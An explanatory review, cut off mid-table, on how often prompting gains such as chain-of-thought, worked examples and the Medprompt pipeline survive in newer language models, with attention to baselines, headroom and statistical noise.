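# How often gains from prompting techniques survive in later language models

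## What it means for a prompting gain to survive a new model

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and the text a user gives it is the prompt. A prompting technique is a reusable way of wording or arranging the prompt to get better output from the same model. Researchers have published many of these techniques, usually with a test score showing that a model did better with the technique than without it. Many of the models in those papers are no longer in use, and the original scores don't show whether the techniques still help on the models that replaced them. Answering that question first requires some idea of how developers make a model, since training is what changes between one model and the next, and a definition of "gain" precise enough to compare across models.

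### How developers train a model

Language models are trained in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as exposure to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, while the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes as knowledge without behavior. A base model holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions, and it may well continue a question with more questions, as a web page might.

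Developers then train the model on pairs of requests and good answers, which yields an instruction-tuned model. Often they add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Reasoning models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The model learns to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. *What Broke & Why* points out that this training can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. A prompt that gets a model to reason in writing therefore produces, for one answer, behavior that later training can make permanent.

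Few developers publish their full training recipe, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then training on 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The institute used the same base to make an "Instruct" model that answers directly and a "Think" model that reasons first. The selected material includes instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for the later stages. Even a base model from 2025 may therefore have been trained on behaviour that users needed early prompting techniques to elicit.

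### What prompts and scaffolds add

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompting technique as a blueprint for structuring a prompt or a sequence of prompts. Such a technique works without changing the model's weights. Zero-shot prompting gives the model no worked examples, and the best-known case is adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Few-shot prompting includes a few worked examples. Ensembling here means that a program samples several answers to one question and picks the most common, which uses several times as much compute.

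A scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around the model. It may call the model repeatedly, store notes between calls, run tools such as a web browser, or check the output. In *Self-Harness* (2026), edits to the scaffold alone raised the model GLM-5's score from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate simulated apps. Prompts and scaffolds are both inference-time interventions, which change how someone runs a model rather than how someone trains it.

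### Gain, headroom and five outcomes

The baseline is a model's score on a test without the technique. The gain is the score with the technique minus the baseline, for the same model and test. Headroom is the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. On a later model, a gain can last, shrink, reverse or be absorbed, and a technique that had no effect on the old model's score can start to help. The invented scores below show one case of each.

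| Outcome | Old model, without → with | New model, without → with | Gain, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts | 40% → 60% | 55% → 75% | 20 → 20 |
| Shrinks | 40% → 60% | 70% → 75% | 20 → 5 |
| Reverses | 40% → 60% | 75% → 71% | 20 → −4 |
| Absorbed | 40% → 60% | 75% → 75% | 20 → 0 |
| Appears | 40% → 40% | 55% → 65% | 0 → 10 |

Calling a gain "absorbed" means that it fell to zero because the newer model does, without being told to, what earlier models had to be prompted to do. Scores alone cannot establish that cause.

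Points can also mislead when the baselines differ. Suppose a technique takes an old model from 40% to 60% and a new one from 90% to 91%. The gain falls from 20 points to 1. But the old model had 60 points of headroom and the new one has 10, so as a share of headroom the gain falls from a third to a tenth. Had the technique still removed a third of the errors, the new model would have reached about 93.3%, a gain of 3.3 points. Most of the apparent collapse, from 20 to 3.3, is then what a higher baseline would produce by itself, and only the remainder calls for another explanation. (This assumes that the new model's remaining errors are as easy to fix as the old one's, which is doubtful. The errors that survive better training are probably the stubborn ones.)

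### Why a gain vanishes

A prompting gain may disappear because a later model has absorbed the technique, which developers can bring about deliberately. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes "context distillation", which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with one. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) applied the idea to instructions and written-out working. A model trained on the final answers it gave when prompted can keep the benefit of the prompt without needing it. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) goes further and argues, from an interpretation of the history and not a measurement, that instruction tuning and reasoning training as a whole took over strategies that users had been typing by hand.

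*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether gains survive, by comparing the same techniques across models on ten multiple-choice tests. On eight Llama, Mistral and Granite models that were not asked to reason, five techniques that call for reasoning added 3.9 to 4.7 points. On four GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models that reason natively, no technique produced a statistically detectable change of more than about half a point in the average. Lack of headroom probably doesn't explain this, because the average score across all the models in the study was below 70% on six of the ten tests. The two groups contain different models, not older and newer versions of the same ones, so the result suggests how reasoning training affects such gains but doesn't track any single gain over time. The baseline is also becoming harder to define, since GPT-5 still wrote out reasoning on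 18.2% of questions when the researchers requested none.

After a model has absorbed the gain from a prompt, using the prompt again can reduce accuracy. In *When Context Returns* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models to reproduce the effect of a helpful prompt and then gave them the prompt again. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups, and the prompt often overturned answers that the model had been getting right. This is one way an absorbed gain could become a reversed one, though nobody has shown that it happened in the large commercial models. Training also cannot absorb every gain. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) constructs a setting in which, under standard assumptions about what the base model can compute, no amount of training lets the model reproduce what the scaffold achieves.

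A gain can also disappear because the test lacks headroom, in which case the technique may still work but the test can no longer measure its effect. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues list 49.2% for their earlier 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and 96.2% for the Think model of the same size. A technique that could have added 20 points to the earlier model's score can add at most 3.8 to the later one's. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the best models score near its observed ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. They rated 29 of 60 widely used tests as highly or very highly saturated. Their index measures how closely the best models' scores cluster, which can also happen at middling scores, so not all 29 lack headroom.

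*SimGuide* (2026), a study of planning agents that receive descriptions of their users, shows within one experiment how a test can become too easy to reveal differences between methods. The test distinguished all five pairs of methods on Llama 3.3 70B, but only three on GPT-4o and two on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Claude, four of the six methods had perfect scores on most tasks. If a gain that disappeared on a newer model returns on a harder test of the same skill, the original test was too easy to show it.

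The remaining possibility is that there was little or no gain to begin with, and the first result came from noise or selection.

### Noise and selection

A test is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 150 questions and accuracy near 80%, this is about 3.3 points. A gain is a difference between two scores, and if their errors are independent the variances add:

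√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 150) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 9 points. A smaller difference could plausibly be chance. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) used tests with the same number of questions. For Llama 3 70B, a rise of 8.67 points on one test was not significant, but a fall of 11.33 points on another was. Detecting the one-point gain in the invented example above, from 90% to 91%, would take roughly 7,000 questions.

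Comparing the answers question by question works much better. Some questions are easy for nearly every model and others are hard, and a paired test removes that shared variation by looking only at the questions where the two conditions disagree. Suppose the baseline gets 120 of 150 questions right and the technique gets 129, a gain of 6 points. If the technique fixed 11 answers and spoiled 2, the standard error of the gain is about 2.4 points and the gain is significant. If it fixed 25 and spoiled 16, the standard error is about 4.2 points and the gain is not significant. Both cases give the same totals, so readers of a paper that reports only totals can't tell whether the gain is significant.

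Models also vary from one run to the next on the same question, and averaging repeated answers reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions. At 50% accuracy, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance, 8 for a paired one, and 2 to 4 for a paired one with averaged answers. Typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small, according to a finding by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

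The problem gets worse when testing whether a gain has changed, because that compares two gains, each with its own error. With 150 questions, accuracy near 80% and unpaired scores throughout, the change must exceed about 13 points to be statistically significant. If a technique gains 10 points on an old model and 2 on a new one, only the old gain is significant, but the drop of 8 points is well within the noise, so these results don't show that the gain has vanished.

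Trying many wordings and reporting only the best biases the measured gain upward, because the top score partly reflects luck. If 16 wordings had no effect and were tested on the same 150 questions, the best would still beat the baseline by nearly 6 points on average, assuming their errors were independent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in programs that let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep whatever scores higher. When the programs used 16 questions to choose instructions, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, it did so by 1 to 5 points.

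The paper that introduced emotional appeals in prompts reported a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated from its figures and got 2.58% when they averaged over all the phrases and tests instead of picking the best phrase. A gain inflated this way would shrink on any retest, even on the original model. Rerunning the old model is therefore the best way to tell an inflated gain from a real one that later training removed, but this is impossible once the developer withdraws the model.

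Scaffolds offer more room for the same error because they have more parts to adjust. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 significant gains from automatically edited scaffolds and attributed, on average, 54% of the gain to fitting the particular test and 14% to extra computing. In the most extreme case, the scaffold solved every task in a household simulation without ever calling the language model. That score would be the same with any model, so it provides no information about how well a model performs. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) documents a simpler source of false gains, which is that the scoring program can now read answers it could not read before.

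### Why "how often" has no single percentage

It is hard to say what share of prompting gains survives, partly because it is unclear which techniques to count. Schulhoff and colleagues catalogued 58 text-based techniques from 1,565 papers, while Preet and colleagues tested eight, counting the plain question as one. Researchers mostly retest famous techniques, which may not be typical.

The choice of models matters at least as much. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that in code generation, gains shrank or reversed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, while the newer of two Qwen models still benefited substantially from some of the same techniques. Counting only the GPT models would suggest that prompting gains decay, counting only the Qwen models would suggest that many of them last, and averaging the two would not describe either family accurately.

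Whether a gain survives also depends on the threshold. A gain that falls from 20 points to 5 survives if the requirement is a significant improvement, but not if it is half the original gain. Any percentage of gains that survive has to be reported with the techniques, tests and pairs of models it is based on, and the rule used to count a gain as surviving.

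## Asking for step-by-step reasoning, by instruction or by example

A prompt can ask for a chain of thought by including worked solutions as examples or by giving an instruction, usually "Let's think step by step". Both techniques became known in 2022, with gains far too large to be noise. Whether those gains lasted depends mostly on the baseline, because later models began to write out their reasoning without being asked.

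### The original results

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of a few-shot prompt. The baseline showed the model example questions with only their answers, and the second added a few sentences of working before each answer. The hardest arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that typically take three or four simple steps.

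Eight worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%. OpenAI's GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and its programming model Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%. Small models lost accuracy, and their working was fluent but made no sense. The 8-billion-weight version of Google's LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, while the 137-billion version rose from 6.5% to 14.3%. In 2022, then, only larger models gained from the technique.

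In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) prompted for step-by-step reasoning without worked examples. They called the model twice, first with the question followed by "Let's think step by step", then with the question, the model's reasoning and a request for the final answer. Compared with a prompt that asked for the answer immediately, this raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples, which had to be written by hand, did better still, with 48.7% and 93.0%.

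Some of the other gains in the same paper were much less reliable. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests with two wordings of the request for a final answer. On GSM8K, the phrase added about as much with either wording (30.3 and 28.0 points). On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the baseline was 12.7% with one wording and 54.3% with the other, so the phrase seemed either to add 42 points or to subtract 2. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% almost certainly means the scoring program could not find a usable answer in most replies. Similar formatting problems appear in the retests of 2025 and 2026.

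### Why written steps help

A language model produces text one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If the first token has to be the answer, the whole calculation must fit into that one step. When the model writes out its working, it can use each intermediate result to produce the tokens that follow, so a long problem turns into several short ones. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model gave 27 when it answered directly, but when it wrote out its working, it calculated that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

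They also tested some rival explanations on LaMDA and PaLM. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, accuracy stayed near the baseline, which is evidence against the idea that extra tokens help only by giving the model more computation. Accuracy also stayed near the baseline when the worked examples gave the answer before the reasoning, which suggests that the examples do more than help the model recall relevant knowledge. Asking for only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is much of the difficulty.

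A later paper, *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Models wrote a plan for each GSM8K problem as a short Python program. The model then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it in writing, or the researchers ran the program. Having a plan did not account for most of the gain over a direct answer. Working through the plan in writing helped more, and running the program gave the best results in most settings. On these problems, written reasoning seems to help mainly by keeping track of a calculation, and a model that can run code has a better way to do that.

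### ChatGPT and the choice of baseline

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some months after both papers. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it under three conditions. In the first, the prompt pushed the model to answer immediately, as in the baseline of Kojima and colleagues. In the second, the model received only the question and could reply freely, and a follow-up call then asked for the final answer. The third added the phrase to the question. The GSM8K results are below, next to those for GPT-3.

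| Prompt | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 10.4% | 44.0% |
| Bare question | – | 75.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 74.4% |

The gain from the phrase, measured against the 2022 baseline, was 30.3 points on GPT-3 and 30.4 on ChatGPT, and as a share of headroom it grew from about a third to more than half. Compared with the bare question, which is what an ordinary user would type, the phrase lowered ChatGPT's score by 1.4 points, a difference well within the noise on 1,319 questions. Written reasoning helped the newer model as much as the older one, but users no longer needed the phrase to get it, since ChatGPT wrote out its steps on most arithmetic questions anyway. Because this behavior was observed directly, the result is as clear a case of absorption as any in this literature.

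The phrase still helped ChatGPT on some tasks, though. When asked to join together the last letters of several words, ChatGPT scored 2.6% on the bare question and 70.4% with the phrase. On a task about people who swap objects with one another, its score rose from 27.7% to 58.9%. In the example that Chen and colleagues print from that task, ChatGPT immediately gave a wrong answer when it had only the question, but traced the swaps and answered correctly when the phrase was added. Whether the technique looks obsolete in a retest therefore depends on whether the retest uses arithmetic or puzzles like these.

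Chen and colleagues conjecture that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on arithmetic problems with step-by-step solutions, and perhaps on the instruction itself. They could not inspect the training data, but one of their samples supports the idea. When asked how many punches a boxer throws, ChatGPT wrote "<<25*3=75>>" mid-sentence. GSM8K's training solutions mark calculations with this notation, and a model is unlikely to produce it without having seen it in training.

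### Which tasks gain from reasoning

Gains differed between arithmetic and other tasks from the start. Wei and colleagues found almost no gain on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, and Kojima and colleagues found a loss of at least 4 points there. People nevertheless came to use the technique for nearly anything that looked like reasoning.

Sprague and colleagues went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with chain of thought. They don't count that difference as a success for chain of thought, because reasoning uses extra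 computation and a fair comparison would give the other method the same amount, for instance for ensembling.

Their own tests, on 14 models and 20 datasets, gave similar results. Reasoning added as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. But on 13 datasets that test knowledge, common sense and looser kinds of reasoning, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset also showed a significant gain, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Of those 59, however, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor, where most of the gain came from the mathematical questions.

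Sprague and colleagues told the models in the baseline condition to answer immediately, so the 66.9 points measure how much worse a model does when it isn't allowed to reason. These figures don't show that people in 2024 gained anything by typing the phrase, since Sprague and colleagues note that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 reason by default on reasoning problems. The effect is larger than the 30 points on GPT-3, which suggests that better models make better use of written steps. Hebenstreit and colleagues (2024) also found that the gains held on newer models, up to GPT-4. This is compatible with the finding that ChatGPT no longer needed the phrase for arithmetic, because a gain can hold on some tasks and against some baselines but disappear on others.

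Writing out the reasoning makes models less accurate on some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested models on tasks that people do worse on when they put their thinking into words, and found that chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on several of them. These included implicit statistical learning (picking up a regularity from examples without being able to state it), visual recognition, and sorting items by a pattern that has exceptions. Such tasks are hard to capture in a verbal rule, and a model that writes one down may then apply it where it fails. If so, training models to reason by default could carry over the harm as well as the benefit.

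### How training absorbed the technique

Developers had two ways to make models reason step by step by default, and the simpler was instruction tuning. If the training data contain word problems followed by worked solutions, the model learns to show its working when given only a question, so the phrase asking for it is no longer needed. The GSM8K benchmark itself came with thousands of such solutions for training.

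The other route is reinforcement learning, which needs no human-written solutions. An idealized example with invented numbers shows why it favours reasoning. Suppose that a model writes out its steps in 10% of its attempts and gets 60% of those right, while it answers at once in the other 90% and gets 20% of those right. Out of 100 attempts, 6 are correct with steps and 18 are correct without. If the developer now trains the model to imitate its correct attempts, the share with steps rises from 10% to 6/24, or 25%. If the two success rates stay the same, the odds in favour of reasoning triple in every round:

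10% → 25% → 50% → 75% → 90%

Nobody has to tell the model to think step by step. It is enough that reasoning sometimes occurs and succeeds more often. (Real training procedures differ in detail, and the success rates themselves improve.)

The argument works only if the model already reasons now and then, as in the first 10% here. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* provides evidence that it does. A model normally continues with the most probable token. When the researchers looked at continuations from the next most probable tokens instead, they frequently found a pre-trained model reasoning step by step without being prompted to. The phrase and reasoning training both made this existing ability more likely to show.

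OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known product of the second route, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in early 2025. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison described o1 as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick. That fairly describes the idea's origin, but o1 does more than the trick did. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that reviews how current models run, o1 learned to try out strategies and recognize its own mistakes within a long chain of thought. When prompted with the phrase, GPT-3 mostly wrote a few sentences that went straight to an answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) points out that while the reasoning depended on the prompt, it also varied with the prompt's wording.

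### The same test on models from 2024

The instruction-tuned models that came between GPT-3 and the reasoning models were trained on a great deal of step-by-step text. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on GSM8K. Mistral trained Mathstral-7B specifically for mathematics. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are general models, and Qwen has the better record on reasoning tests. All three models date from 2024, although the paper came out in August 2026.

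The researchers gave each model one to 16 worked examples, which were either human-written solutions from GSM8K's training set or correct solutions the model itself had written. They compared these prompts with the question alone and with "Let's think step by step". They placed that phrase at the start of the model's reply, so the model had to continue from it. The table gives the best score for each kind of prompt.

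| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Bare question | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| The model's own examples | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The phrase still added 14.1 points for Llama. It added only 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen, about as much as chance could produce between two unpaired scores on a test of this size. Mathstral and Qwen had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because Llama gained 43% of the points it could still gain, compared with 14% for Mathstral and 20% for Qwen.

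Llama's replies suggest why it still benefited from the phrase. In one sample, which the researchers chose for contrast, the question was how much water is in a mixture of two drinks. Without the phrase, Llama's reply began with "16 liters", reached the correct 15 in the explanation, and then returned to 16. Wei and colleagues had also found no benefit when the explanation came after the answer. The phrase puts the reasoning first again. At least in this case, Llama wrote out steps without the phrase, but too late to improve the answer, so its developer had only partly built the technique into the model.

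The effect of worked examples is harder to judge. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen scores at most 83.4% with human-written examples, against 88.6% with the bare question, and they conclude that such examples distract models that already reason well. But their own results table shows Qwen reaching 87.6% with four examples. The discrepancy comes from how the answers were extracted. One method searched each reply for the marker that precedes the final number in GSM8K's solutions. After a single example, Qwen mostly omitted the marker, so this method found no valid answer in 96.5% of its replies and scored it at 3.0%. The other method asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, and scored the same solutions at 86.9%.

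The marker method also made more examples appear to help. Its score for Qwen rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with 16, while the score by the better method fell from 86.9% to 84.5%. The model was learning to use the marker, and its mathematics got slightly worse if anything. When the prompt also contained instructions about the answer format, nearly all replies became readable by either method, but accuracy stayed between 81% and 84%. For Qwen, the format instructions seem to do more harm than the examples, which lower accuracy by one point in the best case.

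Mathstral, by contrast, lost nearly 10 points with GSM8K's human-written examples even though, apart from the runs with one or two examples, at most 1% of its answers were unreadable by either method. Examples as such can't be the cause, because Mathstral scored 83.6% with 16 free-form solutions of its own, compared with 83.8% on the bare question. GSM8K's solutions are terse, and Mathstral plausibly copied their brevity and dropped the longer working it had learned in training. This is a true reversal of the gain, because the same kind of prompt that added 39 points to PaLM lowers the accuracy of a model that reasons well without it. The baselines differ here too, though, because PaLM's used examples with bare answers while Mathstral's used no examples.

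The model's own examples gave the best results for Qwen and Llama, beating the phrase alone by 0.7 and 3.0 points. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because they use the best score from several example counts, and Llama's best score, 84.4%, is well above its others.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about worked examples using a different method. Every prompt included "Please reason step by step", so the experiments measure only what examples add to the instruction. The researchers also began with a scoring problem. Common testing software took the last number in a reply as the answer, although the prompt had asked the model to put its answer in a box. Eight examples improved the uncorrected scores, but when the researchers used the number in the box, the prompt without examples scored highest.

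They then tried several methods of choosing the examples, but none gave a consistent gain on GSM8K or MATH for the stronger models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models. Using solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as examples made no clear difference. Examples significantly improved the results of the older Qwen-7B and Llama 2 7B, both from 2023, and of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024. Qwen-7B and the Qwen2.5 model of nearly the same size are about the closest thing in this literature to a controlled comparison over time, because they have the same developer and took the same tests in the same laboratory. The significant gain from worked examples in the 2023 model had disappeared in its 2024 successor.

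Cheng and colleagues believe that strong models ignore the examples. They report that replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" did little harm, especially to the largest Qwen2.5 model. However, their results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K complicate this explanation. The model got 91 questions wrong both with and without examples, 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. The totals differ by one question, but about half the errors in each condition did not occur in the other. The examples evidently changed what the model wrote, though perhaps only haphazardly, as almost any change to a prompt would. An unchanged score therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the examples.

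Both studies suggest that a new method can look better than it is when compared only with few-shot prompting. Developers and researchers still commonly report a few-shot score with human-written examples as the standard result for a model. On Mathstral, a new method that scored the same as asking the question alone would beat that standard by almost 10 points.

### Reasoning models and the advice of their developers

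When OpenAI released o1, it told users to stop prompting for step-by-step reasoning. VentureBeat's *How to prompt on OpenAI o1* quotes the company's documentation as saying that instructions and examples "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it". Later guidance for the same line of models, reported in The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, told users to avoid the words "think step by step" because the models already reason on their own. OpenAI was less strict about examples. In the version Willison quotes, it recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding some if the output has to meet more complex requirements. This fits the GSM8K results, where examples taught the models little more than a format.

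Measurements mostly agree with this advice. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked models with and without reasoning training to think step by step. Models without it improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models gained marginally and took 20 to 80% longer, which agrees with the near-zero effects that Preet and colleagues measured on open reasoning models. Vaugrante and colleagues had already detected no effect from the phrase on six models that predate the reasoning era. Including examples in the prompt lowered o1-preview's scores on medical questions, a worse result than OpenAI's wording suggests.

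The newest models in these tests are from 2025. By November 2026, *Exstill* reported that every frontier model reasons and that the strongest open models do so by default. Users can now control reasoning through a setting, which is more precise than a phrase in the prompt. OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from "none" to "max", Claude accepts one from "low" to "max", and Gemini has a similar control. A higher level produces longer reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output.

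OpenAI's advice has changed along with the models. Its guide to *GPT-5.5*, a 2026 model, recommends describing the desired outcome and the criteria for success, and avoiding step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". This advice concerns prompts that prescribe particular steps, which is a stronger intervention than asking the model to reason step by step. The reasoning behind it is similar, since a model that plans well may do worse when it has to follow someone else's plan.

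The results of a retest on these models would also depend on the effort setting. At "none", a model might still answer some questions at once, and the phrase could help it as it helped GPT-3. At a high level, the model has usually reasoned at length before it replies, so the phrase can add little. A single figure for the gain on GPT-5.5 couldn't be interpreted without the effort level, just as the figures for ChatGPT couldn't be interpreted without the baseline.

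## Medprompt, a pipeline for medical questions, and the models that followed

Medprompt combines worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and ensembling. Researchers at Microsoft developed it for GPT-4 in 2023. A year later, some of them tested several of its parts separately on o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released, and found that one part no longer helped but another still did.

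In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) reached 90.2% on MedQA with GPT-4, a general model, by changing only the prompts and the program around them. MedQA, the usual test for medical question answering, is a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had special medical training, scored 86.5%. Many researchers at the time assumed that a general model could not match one with such training.

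### How Medprompt works

The pipeline first chooses worked examples to suit each exam question. A separate embedding model turns every question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. A nearest-neighbour search then goes through a large set of practice questions to find the five whose lists are closest to that of the exam question. For a question about chest pain, these would probably be five solved questions about hearts or lungs.

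Each example also includes reasoning, which GPT-4 wrote in advance. GPT-4 worked through every practice question, and the program discarded the ones GPT-4 got wrong. Some bad reasoning survives this filter, because a wrong argument can still reach the right answer. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% on MedQA when the examples used its own reasoning and 83.8% when they used reasoning by medical experts. Qwen and Llama later also did best on GSM8K when the examples used their own solutions.

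Finally, GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer. GPT-4 is slightly more likely to choose options in some positions, regardless of their content, and shuffling keeps this bias from pushing every run towards the same option.

The researchers added Medprompt's parts one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Microsoft's later post about this work, *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, gives the scores at each step.

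| Prompt for GPT-4 | MedQA | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7% | – |
| Random examples, answers only | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| Random examples with reasoning | 87.3% | 3.4 |
| Similar examples with reasoning | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| The same, with voting over five shuffled runs | 90.2% | 1.8 |

Written reasoning added the most. Nori and colleagues credit voting with 2.2 points instead of 1.8, which matches the 90.6% scored by a version that used more computation, with 20 examples and 11 runs. They also warn that adding the parts in a different order would have changed the gain credited to each. On a test of this size, an unpaired difference below roughly 2.5 points could be chance, so only the gain from reasoning is clear by itself. The total gain of 8.5 points, or 46% of the headroom, is far too large to be chance.

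The gain also doesn't appear to come from choosing a pipeline that happened to suit the test questions. The researchers held out a fifth of the questions while developing Medprompt, and GPT-4 scored slightly higher on those than on the rest (91.3% and 90.6%, averaged over nine medical tests). Medprompt also added 7.3 points on exams in other fields, such as law, accounting and nursing, compared with 7.1 on the medical tests.

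### o1-preview against GPT-4 with Medprompt

OpenAI released o1-preview ten months after the Medprompt paper. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, report that the model scored 96.0% on MedQA without the pipeline. They also tested it on the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the answers. On that exam, o1-preview scored 98.2%, against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

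The paper lists both scores for o1-preview as the result of a simple prompt without examples, but they almost certainly include voting. In the detailed results, a single plain prompt scores 94.9% on MedQA and 95.6% on the Japanese exam. Adding a vote over 15 runs and a fuller description of the task raises the scores to 96.0% and 98.1%, which match the headline figures to within rounding. Microsoft also labels the headline scores "0 shot ensemble" in a chart.

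This matters for the claim that the new model makes the pipeline unnecessary, because voting is one of the pipeline's three parts. The claim still holds on MedQA, where o1-preview with one plain prompt leads GPT-4 with Medprompt by 4.7 points. On the Japanese exam, the lead shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.9, or eight questions out of 275, which could be chance.

GPT-4 with Medprompt stayed ahead on one test, the Clinical Knowledge part of MMLU, scoring 95.8% against 93.6%. That part has 265 questions, so the lead is about six questions and could be due to chance.

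o1-preview may simply know more medicine than GPT-4, so these results don't yet show what happened to the gain from Medprompt. GPT-4o, an August 2024 model without reasoning training, is a useful comparison. It scored 84.4% on MedQA with the question alone and about 92% with Medprompt, so the pipeline removed about half of its errors, much as it had for GPT-4. Since Medprompt still helped this newer model, parts of the pipeline probably became redundant on o1-preview because of its reasoning training and not just another year of progress.

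### Medprompt's parts on o1-preview

The researchers tried several techniques on o1-preview one at a time. The table gives the accuracy with one plain prompt, then the change in points from each technique.

| Test | Plain prompt | Five random examples | Five similar examples | Tailored description | Vote over 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9% | −1.4 | −2.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Japanese exam | 95.6% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
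| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 81.4% | 0.0 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.6% | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| US licensing exam, sample | 94.0% | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
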